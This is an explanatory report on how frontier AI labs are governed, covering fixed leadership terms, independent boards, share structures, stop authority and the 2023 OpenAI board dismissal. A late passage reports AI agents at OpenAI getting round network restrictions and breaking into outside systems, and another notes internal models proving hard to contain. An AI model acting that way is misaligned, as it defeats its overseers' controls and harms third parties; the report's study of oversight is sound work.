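# Fixed-Term Leadership and Independent Oversight Boards for Frontier AI Labs

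## The proposal and who controls the leading AI labs now

Frontier AI labs develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Founders run most of these companies without fixed terms, and in several cases they also hold enough votes to choose the directors whose job is to supervise them.

One proposal for changing this has two parts. The first would limit how long one person can lead a lab, through a fixed term or scheduled rotation. The second would make the leader answer to an independent oversight board. Its members would not work for the managers or hold any investment in the company, and the managers could not remove them at will. In the strong version, the board could halt a training run or a release, and could dismiss the leader. No leading lab has publicly adopted both parts.

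Fixed terms and independent oversight could each make up for a weakness in the other. A founder who controls the board can get a term renewed, rewrite the rule, or hand the title to an ally and keep running the company as chairman, so an end date binds only if somebody else decides what happens when it arrives. Without an end date, a board that wants to remove a sitting chief executive has to pick a moment, give a reason and hold out against staff and investors who prefer the incumbent. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). With a fixed term, the leader goes unless the board votes to renew, so the board need not accuse anyone of anything. Long tenure can also gradually weaken oversight, because a leader who stays for twenty years will probably have helped choose most of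 the people on the supervising body.

One objection to fixed terms is that a lab might lose the person who understands it best in the middle of a dangerous project. A chief executive in their final year might also rush out a model or lose influence. An outside board with the power to halt projects could halt the wrong ones. How much weight these objections deserve depends on whether the overseers would judge risk better than the founders do, which is a hard empirical question.

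The question of who controls the labs became pressing in the autumn of 2026. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could drive humanity extinct and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly, according to *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026). Two months later, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported that many staff at both companies doubted their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far beyond the ones they sell, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem fixable, others wanted training to stop, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it may slow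 down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The staff may be wrong about the models, and an outside board might do no better. But customers and the public may never learn of a decision to keep using a model internally, so it matters who inside the company can overrule it.

### Boards, terms and votes

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the board of directors, and the board appoints the chief executive, who runs the business. Shareholders who want to remove a chief executive normally cannot do so themselves and must elect directors who will. Molla points out in *SpaceX filings reportedly show no one can fire Elon Musk* that the board can usually fire the chief executive even at founder-led companies with unequal voting rights.

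Three kinds of time limit are easy to confuse. A fixed term is an appointment that ends on a set date unless someone renews it. A term limit caps the total time one person may hold the post. A chief executive on a four-year fixed term could stay for thirty years if the board kept renewing the appointment and no term limit applied. Under rotation, several people take turns in the post on a schedule.

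Removal at will lets a board dismiss a leader for any reason, including a disagreement about whether a model is ready, while removal for cause requires one of a list of grounds, such as misconduct. A fixed term with removal only for cause can make a leader more secure than having no term. If a lab gave its chief executive five years on those conditions, nobody could remove that person in year two over a safety dispute. The same protection is useful for overseers, because it lets them displease managers without losing their seats.

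Power over who leads a lab is also distinct from stop authority, which is the power to halt a training run or a release, not just advise against it. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, Stokel-Walker reports. A committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can overrule that decision and halt the release. The committee's chair testified in court that it has delayed models, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), a review by critics of the company's restructuring. It is less clear who has stop authority at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the company's prospectus sending such decisions to the board.

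Founders mostly keep control through dual-class shares, which give some shares more votes than others. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and the founder's ten carry ten votes each while the other ninety carry one. The founder has 100 votes to everyone else's 90, and so can win every election with a tenth of the shares. With ten-vote shares, a founder needs just over one share in eleven for a majority. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

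Dual-class shares have not obviously hurt investors. Ritter's data on technology companies go back to 1980. In the three years after listing, those with dual-class shares outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points, and those with a single class did 2.4 points worse than similar stocks. Selection may explain part of the gap, because the companies investors most want can insist on such terms. Share prices are also a poor guide to whether anyone could stop a founder from making a dangerous decision.

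Stock exchange rules also make exceptions for founder-controlled companies. Nasdaq defines a "controlled company" as one in which a single person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors or fully independent nomination and pay committees, but it must have an independent audit committee. Both Anthropic and SpaceX describe themselves as controlled companies in their prospectuses.

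Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are also public benefit corporations, for-profit companies with a legal duty to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). This legal form allows directors to put safety ahead of earnings, but the public cannot make them do so. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that directors can balance public interests against stockholder value but are directly accountable only to stockholders. To address this, the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake that elects most of the directors.

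### Four tests of independence

Companies call many bodies independent. Four tests help to tell how far the word is true: appointment, removal, pay and information.

The appointment test is whether managers choose their own overseers. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and Frazier thought this could either help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. The removal test is who can remove a member, and when. A director who can be removed over one vote has a reason to consider that risk before voting.

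Pay includes fees, shares and anything else whose value rises with the company's. Anthropic's trustees pass this test on paper. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is harder to judge. It owned 26% of the company when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion, so the money for its charitable work depends on the commercial success of the company it oversees. Most of its directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

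Overseers' access to information gets the least attention and may matter most. If they learn of an alarming test result only when the chief executive decides to tell them, they cannot use their powers in time, whatever the charter allows. They need their own staff, direct access to the company's internal auditors, or the right to question researchers without a manager present. Outsiders can rarely check whether a board has any of these. Aprill complained that companies do not have to publish much about how they govern themselves.

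### Who can remove the leaders of five labs

Recent filings have made it clearer who controls the leading labs. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), a signed agreement with the state, ties that control to a special class of stock and lasts as long as the nonprofit holds it. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a split of votes between the Trust and the founders. For SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, the main document is SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended prospectus from that June. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so control of it depends on Alphabet's shares.

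| Lab | Who leads, and since when | Who can remove that person | Who holds the deciding votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive since 2019 apart from a few days in November 2023 | The company's board | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can replace the whole board |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive since the founding in 2021 | The company's board | The Trust for four of seven board seats; the seven founders, with 50.1%, for the other three and for general shareholder votes |
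| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, head of DeepMind since 2010 and of the merged Google DeepMind since 2023 | Alphabet's management and board | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through shares with ten votes each |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive since the founding in 2004 | The company's board | Zuckerberg, through shares with ten votes each |
| SpaceX's AI division | Elon Musk, since the founding of xAI in 2023 | Only holders of Class B shares, most of which Musk owns | Musk, with about 82.4% of votes after the share offering, according to SpaceX |

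All five leaders founded or co-founded the lab they run, or the company it grew out of. None has a publicly known end date.

The third column makes some of these boards look more powerful than they are. Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then use his votes to replace them. The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic answer mainly to someone other than the chief executive, though Altman is also a director of the Foundation. OpenAI's arrangements may soon face more scrutiny. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that the company submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June 2026 but had not decided when to list.

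SpaceX is the extreme case of control by one person. Its AI division, formerly xAI, became SpaceXAI, and in October *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reported that Musk would rename it SpaceXSI. SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and their holders elect 51% of the board, rounded up to a whole number of seats. Only a vote of Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he owns most of the Class B shares. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also states that his holding includes about 1.3 billion restricted shares, which he can vote before meeting their performance conditions. When other Class B holders sell, their shares generally convert to one-vote shares, so Musk's share of the vote can grow over time if he keeps his.

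Three officials responsible for public pension money in New York and California objected to the structure before the offering. In *Letter to SpaceX re*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost called it more restrictive than those of Meta, Alphabet or Snap, because removing Musk would require his own vote. They relied on press reports that Musk held about 42% of the equity and about 79% of the votes, slightly below the later figure.

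Shareholders would have little success pressing SpaceX in other ways. To sue directors or officers on the company's behalf, an investor or group needs 3% of the shares, a stake SpaceX valued at about $53 billion. To put a proposal to a shareholders' meeting, they must have held a similar stake for at least six months and must solicit holders of 67% of the votes. Shareholders proposing a fixed term would have to meet those requirements and then win Musk's support. Unless the law changes, only Musk can impose a time limit on his own leadership of SpaceX, and much the same is true of Zuckerberg at Meta.

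### What the companies have promised in writing

Charters and share classes determine who can replace whom. A company's safety framework is the public document that explains how it will handle catastrophic risks from its models, and it should specify who makes the decisions when a model looks dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, published a score for each company on each criterion, with supporting quotations and reasons.

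The totals were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the best available practice (75%) and the median (20%) was widest in governance. The researchers suggest that this is because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while some of the science of measuring AI risk does not exist yet. If so, companies could adopt the missing governance practices now.

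On board-level oversight of risk, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or below. Most companies also lacked the posts and functions that would keep a board informed. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, though Anthropic scored 75%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

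Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so the board scores don't rank how well each board can restrain its chief executive. They caution that written commitments may not match practice, that they checked whether a commitment was present but not its quality, and that scoring involves subjective judgment. Anthropic scored 25% even though a trust elects most of its directors. The trust's power comes from the company's charter and shares, which a safety framework need not describe. OpenAI's 90% doesn't show whether its directors would prevail in another fight with Altman.

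The wording of these documents still matters because California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. Most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, which gives their directors and any court very little to enforce. Most also leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto.

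## Designs for AI labs modelled on central banks and other independent bodies

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for giving the chief executive of an AI lab a fixed term, a term limit or a rotating post. Writers on lab governance have mostly proposed redesigning the bodies around the chief executive rather than changing the chief executive's tenure. Austin (2026) argues more broadly in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that few people have described a more democratic alternative to control by executives and officials, even though most Americans want federal regulation of AI and 63% in one Wall Street Journal poll favoured a pause in development.

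Existing designs include terms or rotation only for overseers and for one minor post. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes three-year terms for members of an outside review body. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests rotating responsibility for carrying out an emergency pause among senior staff. In 2024 OpenAI was already rotating the members of its internal safety advisory group every year. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, considered this a weakness because it left the group little time to build institutional memory. These designs therefore help more with deciding who should face a chief executive when a term ends than with deciding how long the term should be.

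### The Federal Reserve

Caputo, a legal researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses American independent agencies as a model, especially the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. A president who controlled the Fed could overstimulate the economy before every election, with the damage coming later. Caputo sees a similar conflict inside a lab, between commercial growth and the public good it promises in its charter.

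The president nominates the seven governors on the Fed's board, and the Senate confirms them for 14-year terms, one of which expires every two years. A governor who has served a full term cannot serve another. The president also picks one governor to chair the board for four years, again with the Senate's consent, and can renew that appointment. Alan Greenspan chaired the Fed for more than 18 years through such renewals. The president can remove a governor only for cause. The Fed funds itself with interest on the government securities it holds, so Congress cannot pressure it by cutting its budget.

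Long terms protect the Fed's governors against pressure from the president. In a lab, much of the pressure comes from the chief executive, so the safety overseers are the ones who need that protection. A lab that gave its chief executive a 14-year term and allowed removal only for cause would be protecting the wrong person. The Fed chair's four-year term is a closer match for the chief executive's post, but it is renewable, and Greenspan's record shows that a renewable term may do little to limit how long someone stays.

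In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found lower inflation where central banks were more independent, with no visible loss of growth. This is a correlation, and Adam Posen offered a good rival explanation for it. He argued that countries with a strong financial industry opposed to inflation tend to get both an independent central bank and low inflation, in which case independence may do little by itself. Researchers also tend to score independence from legal texts, but governments can put pressure on banks that are legally independent. Evidence on AI labs would be even harder to gather, because nobody publishes a measure of how close a lab came to a disaster that is comparable to monthly inflation figures.

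Legal limits on removing officials without cause have recently been challenged. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep members of two other agencies out of office while their cases continued, but it set the Fed apart as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". That August Trump moved to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. Lower courts temporarily blocked the dismissal, and the Supreme Court left her in office while it considered the case, which it heard in January 2026.

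The president's claim to remove officials rests on the Constitution, and a chief executive has no such claim against a company's charter. But the Cook case also depended on what counts as cause and who judges it, and a lab would face the same questions. If the charter let the chief executive decide that an overseer had committed misconduct, the overseer would have very little protection against removal.

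### Protecting the people who test the models

Caputo's main concern is how OpenAI's board learned of dangers. In 2024 the company's Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The team reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to refer a case to management and the board. Management then made the decision, subject to a board veto.

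But the chief executive appointed the advisory group's members and its chair after consulting the board, and no written rule protected them from dismissal. If the testers found a risk and the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board therefore depended on the chief executive's appointees for advice on when to overrule the chief executive.

Under Caputo's plan, the board would have to ratify appointments to these groups, and their members would be protected against removal. The company would also set aside money for their work that did not depend on its continued growth, so that they could stand up to management without risking their livelihoods. Safety staff would report directly to the board or a similar body.

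A company could do all this without changing its share structure, which makes it one of the easier designs to adopt. It would also help with access to information, where outside boards are often weakest. But its strength depends on the board, and at Meta, Zuckerberg can replace the directors whose ratification it would require. Holding the reserved money in the lab's own shares would again tie the safety team to the company's growth.

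Caputo accepts that the arrangement would slow decisions and use resources. He thinks that external regulation would still be necessary, and that OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss Altman shows that institutions alone might not be enough. The *Harvard Law Review*'s chapter *Artificial Intelligence* is more pessimistic, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic will probably drift towards profit even with limits on their shareholders, because nothing constrains the power of their other stakeholders. If so, protecting a few dozen safety staff may achieve little when most of their colleagues want to release the product.

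### How quickly an appointer can replace a board

Staggered terms protect a board by making it slow to capture. If a board has *n* seats with evenly staggered terms of *T* years, a seat opens every *T/n* years. The Federal Reserve Board has seven seats with 14-year terms, so one opens every two years. A president needs four appointments for a majority, which takes six years if the first seat opens just after the president takes office and eight if a seat opened just before.

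For any odd number of seats *n* and term length *T*, the time from the first opening to the one that completes a majority is *T(n − 1)/2n*, a little under half a term. Lengthening the terms therefore extends this time much more than adding seats does. A board of five would need 15-year terms to match the Fed's six years.

| Board | Seats and term | A seat opens every | From first opening to a majority |
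|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve governors | 7 seats, 14 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| Review body of Rosenbacke and colleagues at its largest, if staggered | 7 seats, 3 years | 5 months | 15 months |
| The same body at its smallest, if staggered | 5 seats, 3 years | 7 months | 14 months |
| Five trustees, if staggered | 5 seats, 1 year | 2.4 months | 5 months |

Five trustees on one-year terms can all be replaced within a year, even if their terms are staggered. An appointer who wanted a different board could wait for the terms to expire, so a rule that trustees can be removed only for cause gives them little protection.

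The calculation assumes that everyone serves a full term. Fed governors often leave early, which gives presidents more appointments than the schedule implies. The calculation also assumes a single appointer whose aims stay the same throughout. If the sitting members choose their own successors, it shows how quickly the board could change its own position, and an outsider may have no way to influence who joins.

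Overseers' terms need to be long compared with the chief executive's. If a lab appointed its chief executive for five years at a time under a seven-member board with Fed-style terms, at most three board seats would open during the first five years. Even a chief executive who influenced all of those appointments would face renewal by a board with at least four members who predated them. If overseers served three-year terms instead, every seat would come up before the first renewal. Even with Fed-style terms, at least five seats would have opened by the end of the chief executive's second term, making a second renewal a much weaker test, which is an argument for a two-term limit.

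### A supervisor who can stop the work

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this a good step, but object that evaluators with such access can still only look, warn and publish. Amodei had cited bank supervision as a model, but a bank does not choose whether to pay its supervisor. The supervisor can also escalate through known steps, from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend.

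Their alternative is a supervisory team inside each lab, with money from a pooled fund to which all participating labs contribute. A concern would go first to a named senior person at the lab, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person holding the stop authority would not report to the chief executive, and the lab could not dismiss them. They could use it on a short published list of actions:

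- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, meaning a sealed test environment.

The other measures are meant to give the supervisor the information it needs. Every consequential decision would have a named owner and a record begun before anyone acts on the decision. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. The supervisor would read the full record, while the public would get a summary without the objectors' names so that a junior researcher could object safely. Any later review would judge the quality of the decision rather than its outcome, because people who expect punishment for bad outcomes learn to avoid hard cases. The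 paper's example is a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients.

For each generation of model, labs would also publish how long it took from the start of training until the model was ready for release, and how long an independent team with full access needed to finish a review. The independent body would decide beforehand what counted as a complete review. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not treat any particular ratio between the two times as safe. They worry about "review debt", which builds up when a lab starts on the next model before anyone has dealt with the open questions about the last one. Each lab would therefore announce in advance what had to be finished before it took its next big step.

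A lab could publish its decision records, time limits and a map of who holds which powers without needing anyone else's agreement. An enforceable power to stop its work would require a contract with an outside party, and the paper accepts that such a contract is least binding when it is most needed. A lab facing a stop on years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. Lasting oversight would need legislation.

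The design of the independent body is also unfinished. Its term sheet specifies five to seven members, none from a lab or fund under review, and caps each contributor's share of the money at 20%. Only a majority of the other members could remove a member, so the body would do better on the removal test than most real boards. But the term sheet leaves open who appoints the members. It also gives the body only the power to publish judgments, while elsewhere in the paper the body receives unresolved disputes and can extend an emergency stop. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

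A supervisor with every power on the list might still not use them. The Swiss regulator FINMA had raised concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that supervisors record and review their decisions not to act. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't make supervisors more willing to take difficult action.

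*The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), by a political economy professor who has helped Meta design outside oversight of content moderation, makes a more modest proposal. Anthropic would set up an external board of five to seven people with a contractual right to see safety evaluations, deployment decisions and internal deliberations. A vote of the board or a petition by employees could trigger a 90-day delay to a deployment, pending an independent review. The professor compares Anthropic with Frederick the Great, the enlightened king of Prussia whose successors were not bound by his values. A lab's good intentions may likewise last only as long as the leader who holds them remains in charge.

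Ninety days is long enough to embarrass a company and let outsiders examine the evidence, but short enough that a company might agree to it. The contract would need to define "deployment" to include internal use as well as release to customers, because otherwise the board would have no power over a model that the lab didn't release.

### A board that has to vote yes

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an expert board for a US government project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Work would stop unless the board approved it, whereas most boards let work continue unless a majority stops it. The design assumes that Congress has given the board binding legal authority.

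The project would stop at set checkpoints: before training begins, after the main phase of training, before internal use, and before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going further is safe. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. If approval required five of seven votes, three doubtful members could hold a model back, which they could not do on a board that decides by simple majority.

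A rule like this also makes a board harder to capture. An appointer who wanted models approved with little scrutiny would need to fill five of the seven seats instead of four. With Fed-style terms, the fifth seat opens eight years after the first.

Between checkpoints, any technical employee who suspected an imminent and extreme risk could halt a training run through a single point of contact. This contact is the rotating post mentioned earlier, and its holder would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A longer pause would need approval from progressively more senior people, and finally from the board. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that an employee could use this power for sabotage, and relies on the need for senior approval after the first hour or so to limit the damage.

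The obvious drawback is that a minority could block safe work. The design therefore depends heavily on who sits on the board, and expertise in AI risk is hard to certify. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and warns against treating a strong publication record in machine learning as a qualification. The nearest existing models are nuclear safety bodies. The five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission make binding safety rules, while the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can demand access and a reply to its advice, which the Department of Energy may reject.

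Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board's own power by confining it to technical safety and leaving strategy to others, but admits that the line between the two isn't sharp. The proposal sets no term for board members. A private lab could write the supermajority rule into its charter, but unless an act of Congress backed the rule, whoever can amend the charter could remove it.

### A citizens' assembly

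The designs so far hand power to experts. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, would bring in the public through citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence and deliberate before making recommendations. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, sets out a plan in three tiers, with the fastest first:

1. AI companies use their own chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people, and produce an interim draft of principles within months.
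2. Participants deliberate with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct the draft.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace it.

Some parts of these designs already exist. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. The model was less biased in some areas than the standard version. In 2022 Meta's forum on harassment in virtual reality brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries. Both were consultations, and the companies decided what to do with the results.

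The first tier would lack independence, since the labs would own the tool that gathers and summarises the public's views on the labs. Landemore acknowledges this and cites an investigation by The Economist, which found that AI models often express more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries. She suggests using several models together so that there is a record of where they disagree. A handful of companies would still control all the models, which is one reason she wants the slower tiers to follow.

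No court could enforce the resulting document. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments violate daily but which has gained weight over decades. An assembly of this kind would not remove a chief executive or halt a training run, but it could give an oversight board that did either a document to cite and some public backing if the company resisted.

### Rivals who do not slow down

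Rotating chief executives does not address the fear that caution will hand the lead to a competitor, because each new chief executive faces the same competitors. The companies have been emphatic about this fear. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 lab employees, including Amodei, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. In December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked on the same day for strict limits. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy, as of 2025, let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was pulling ahead.

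In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that the frontier AI race resembles a stag hunt, though people misread it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, hunters who stay together catch a stag and eat well. A hunter who leaves to chase a hare gets a small but certain meal, and the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather share the stag, so they need confidence in each other more than they need coercion.

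Suppose, for illustration, that slowing down together is worth 4 to each lab, racing is worth 3 whatever the others do, and slowing down while a rival races is worth nothing. A lab with one rival should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than 75% likely to do the same. With four rivals acting independently, any one of which could spoil the slowdown, each would have to be about 93% likely to keep to it. Verification can raise the likelihood that rivals comply. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators working for the labs, against risk thresholds the labs set, would reassure a competitor or a foreign government. They therefore propose an assembly independent of both labs and governments, which could act as a witness that all sides believe.

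If racing while the others hold back were worth 5 instead, a lab would do better by racing whatever it expected the others to do, and trust would not help. Which of these two games the labs are in depends largely on how dangerous their leaders think a race would be, and the leaders disagree. In an interview that Austin quotes, Altman said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. A board that can choose the next chief executive therefore has some influence over whether its own lab races, but none over its rivals.

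The objection is also much stronger against stop authority than against fixed terms. Changing leaders every five years slows a lab little, except perhaps around the handover, whereas halting a training run while other labs continue may lose it its place at the frontier. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have binding stops take effect only once a set number of labs had signed up, as with some treaties. *The Enlightened Absolutists* similarly suggests that Anthropic accept outside halt authority on condition that OpenAI and Google DeepMind do too.

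The first lab to make a conditional promise gives up very little, and the others lose an excuse. But one determined holdout can keep the arrangement from starting. SpaceX and Chinese labs would be obvious candidates, although Musk publicly agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace. Rosenbacke and colleagues also hope that customers such as hospitals and banks will favour labs whose decisions they can defend, but concede this will happen only if buyers start asking for it.

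### Terms that outlast the decisive period

A four-year term that began in January 2027 would end in 2031, well after some people close to the work expect the most important decisions to be made. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, sees "a meaningful risk" that AI will take over within six months to a year. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If these forecasts are right, the first handover would come too late to affect those decisions.

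A lab could make a term limit take effect sooner by counting years already served. With a cap of eight years, Altman's time would run out in 2027 and Amodei's in 2029, while Hassabis and Zuckerberg would be long past the limit. But several labs would then change leaders during the period the forecasters worry about, after a final year in which a departing chief executive might rush or lose authority. It's hard to see a good way to avoid this, because a term short enough to matter on these forecasts would force a handover during that period.

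Short timelines also change the value of staggering. On a board with Fed-style terms, one of seven seats opens in a typical two-year period. Long terms would therefore keep the first set of overseers in place throughout the decisive period, which is excellent if someone independent chose them but very bad if the founders did. If these forecasts are right, a lab should worry much more about who makes the first appointments than about term lengths.

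The forecasts may be wrong. The AI Futures Project has just shortened its timeline considerably, and could lengthen it again. Even if AI systems that can do research arrive, the people who direct them would still need supervision. If a lab rejected fixed terms in 2026 because it expected everything to be settled by 2028, that decision would look unwise if the same chief executive were still in charge in 2032, with a much more powerful product.

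Other parts of these designs need no waiting period. A lab could publish its decision records almost at once, and Landemore put the quick consultation first because she thought there might not be time for anything else. But overseers also need time to understand what they are seeing. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got round network restrictions and broke into outside systems. Engineers with full access noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. A two-month delay would use up between a sixth and a third of the time available on Christiano's horizon.

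## OpenAI: a board that dismissed its chief executive and lost

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. Within five days he was back and most of them were leaving. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him, and no founder held votes that could overturn the decision. OpenAI therefore shows better than any other lab what a board needs besides legal authority.

### Why the board could dismiss Altman

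OpenAI started in 2015 as a tax-exempt nonprofit funded by donations. It later needed more capital, so it created for-profit subsidiaries that could sell equity to investors. Employees moved into one of these subsidiaries and also received equity. The nonprofit's board still oversaw the whole organisation, as the *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains. Investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI advised them on its website to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

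A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to the charity's purpose, and normally only another director or the state attorney general can sue them for breaching those duties. Microsoft invested $10 billion within months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 but got no vote on who ran OpenAI. Altman did not have the kind of founder's shares that protect Zuckerberg and Musk.

The directors also did not have to prove misconduct. David Schizer, a law professor and expert witness in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's main responsibilities. Piedmont Exedra reported him as saying that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who it decides isn't advancing the mission.

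Three of the board's six members worked for OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three outsiders were the policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. A dismissal needed four votes, so the outsiders needed one insider to join them, and Sutskever did.

### Five days in November

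The board announced the dismissal on Friday 17 November. It said it had dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but gave no example. Brockman resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and two days later the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch.

Microsoft had almost no warning of the dismissal. By Monday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) recounts that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow them. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees' letter opposing it. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

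Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Altman regained his seat the following March. The new directors had mostly held senior positions in government and the technology industry, while the three who left had been closer to AI safety.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, studies "mission guardians", his term for self-appointed people with power to override investors for a company's mission. He thinks the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Fried told Gioino that they believed Altman could not be trusted to run a safe OpenAI, but he is still there, while they and several leading safety researchers have left. Fried seems right about the immediate result. It is harder to say what OpenAI would look like if the board had never acted, since some of those researchers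 might have left anyway.

### Trust or safety

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board. It found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the decision, Stokel-Walker reports. It also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

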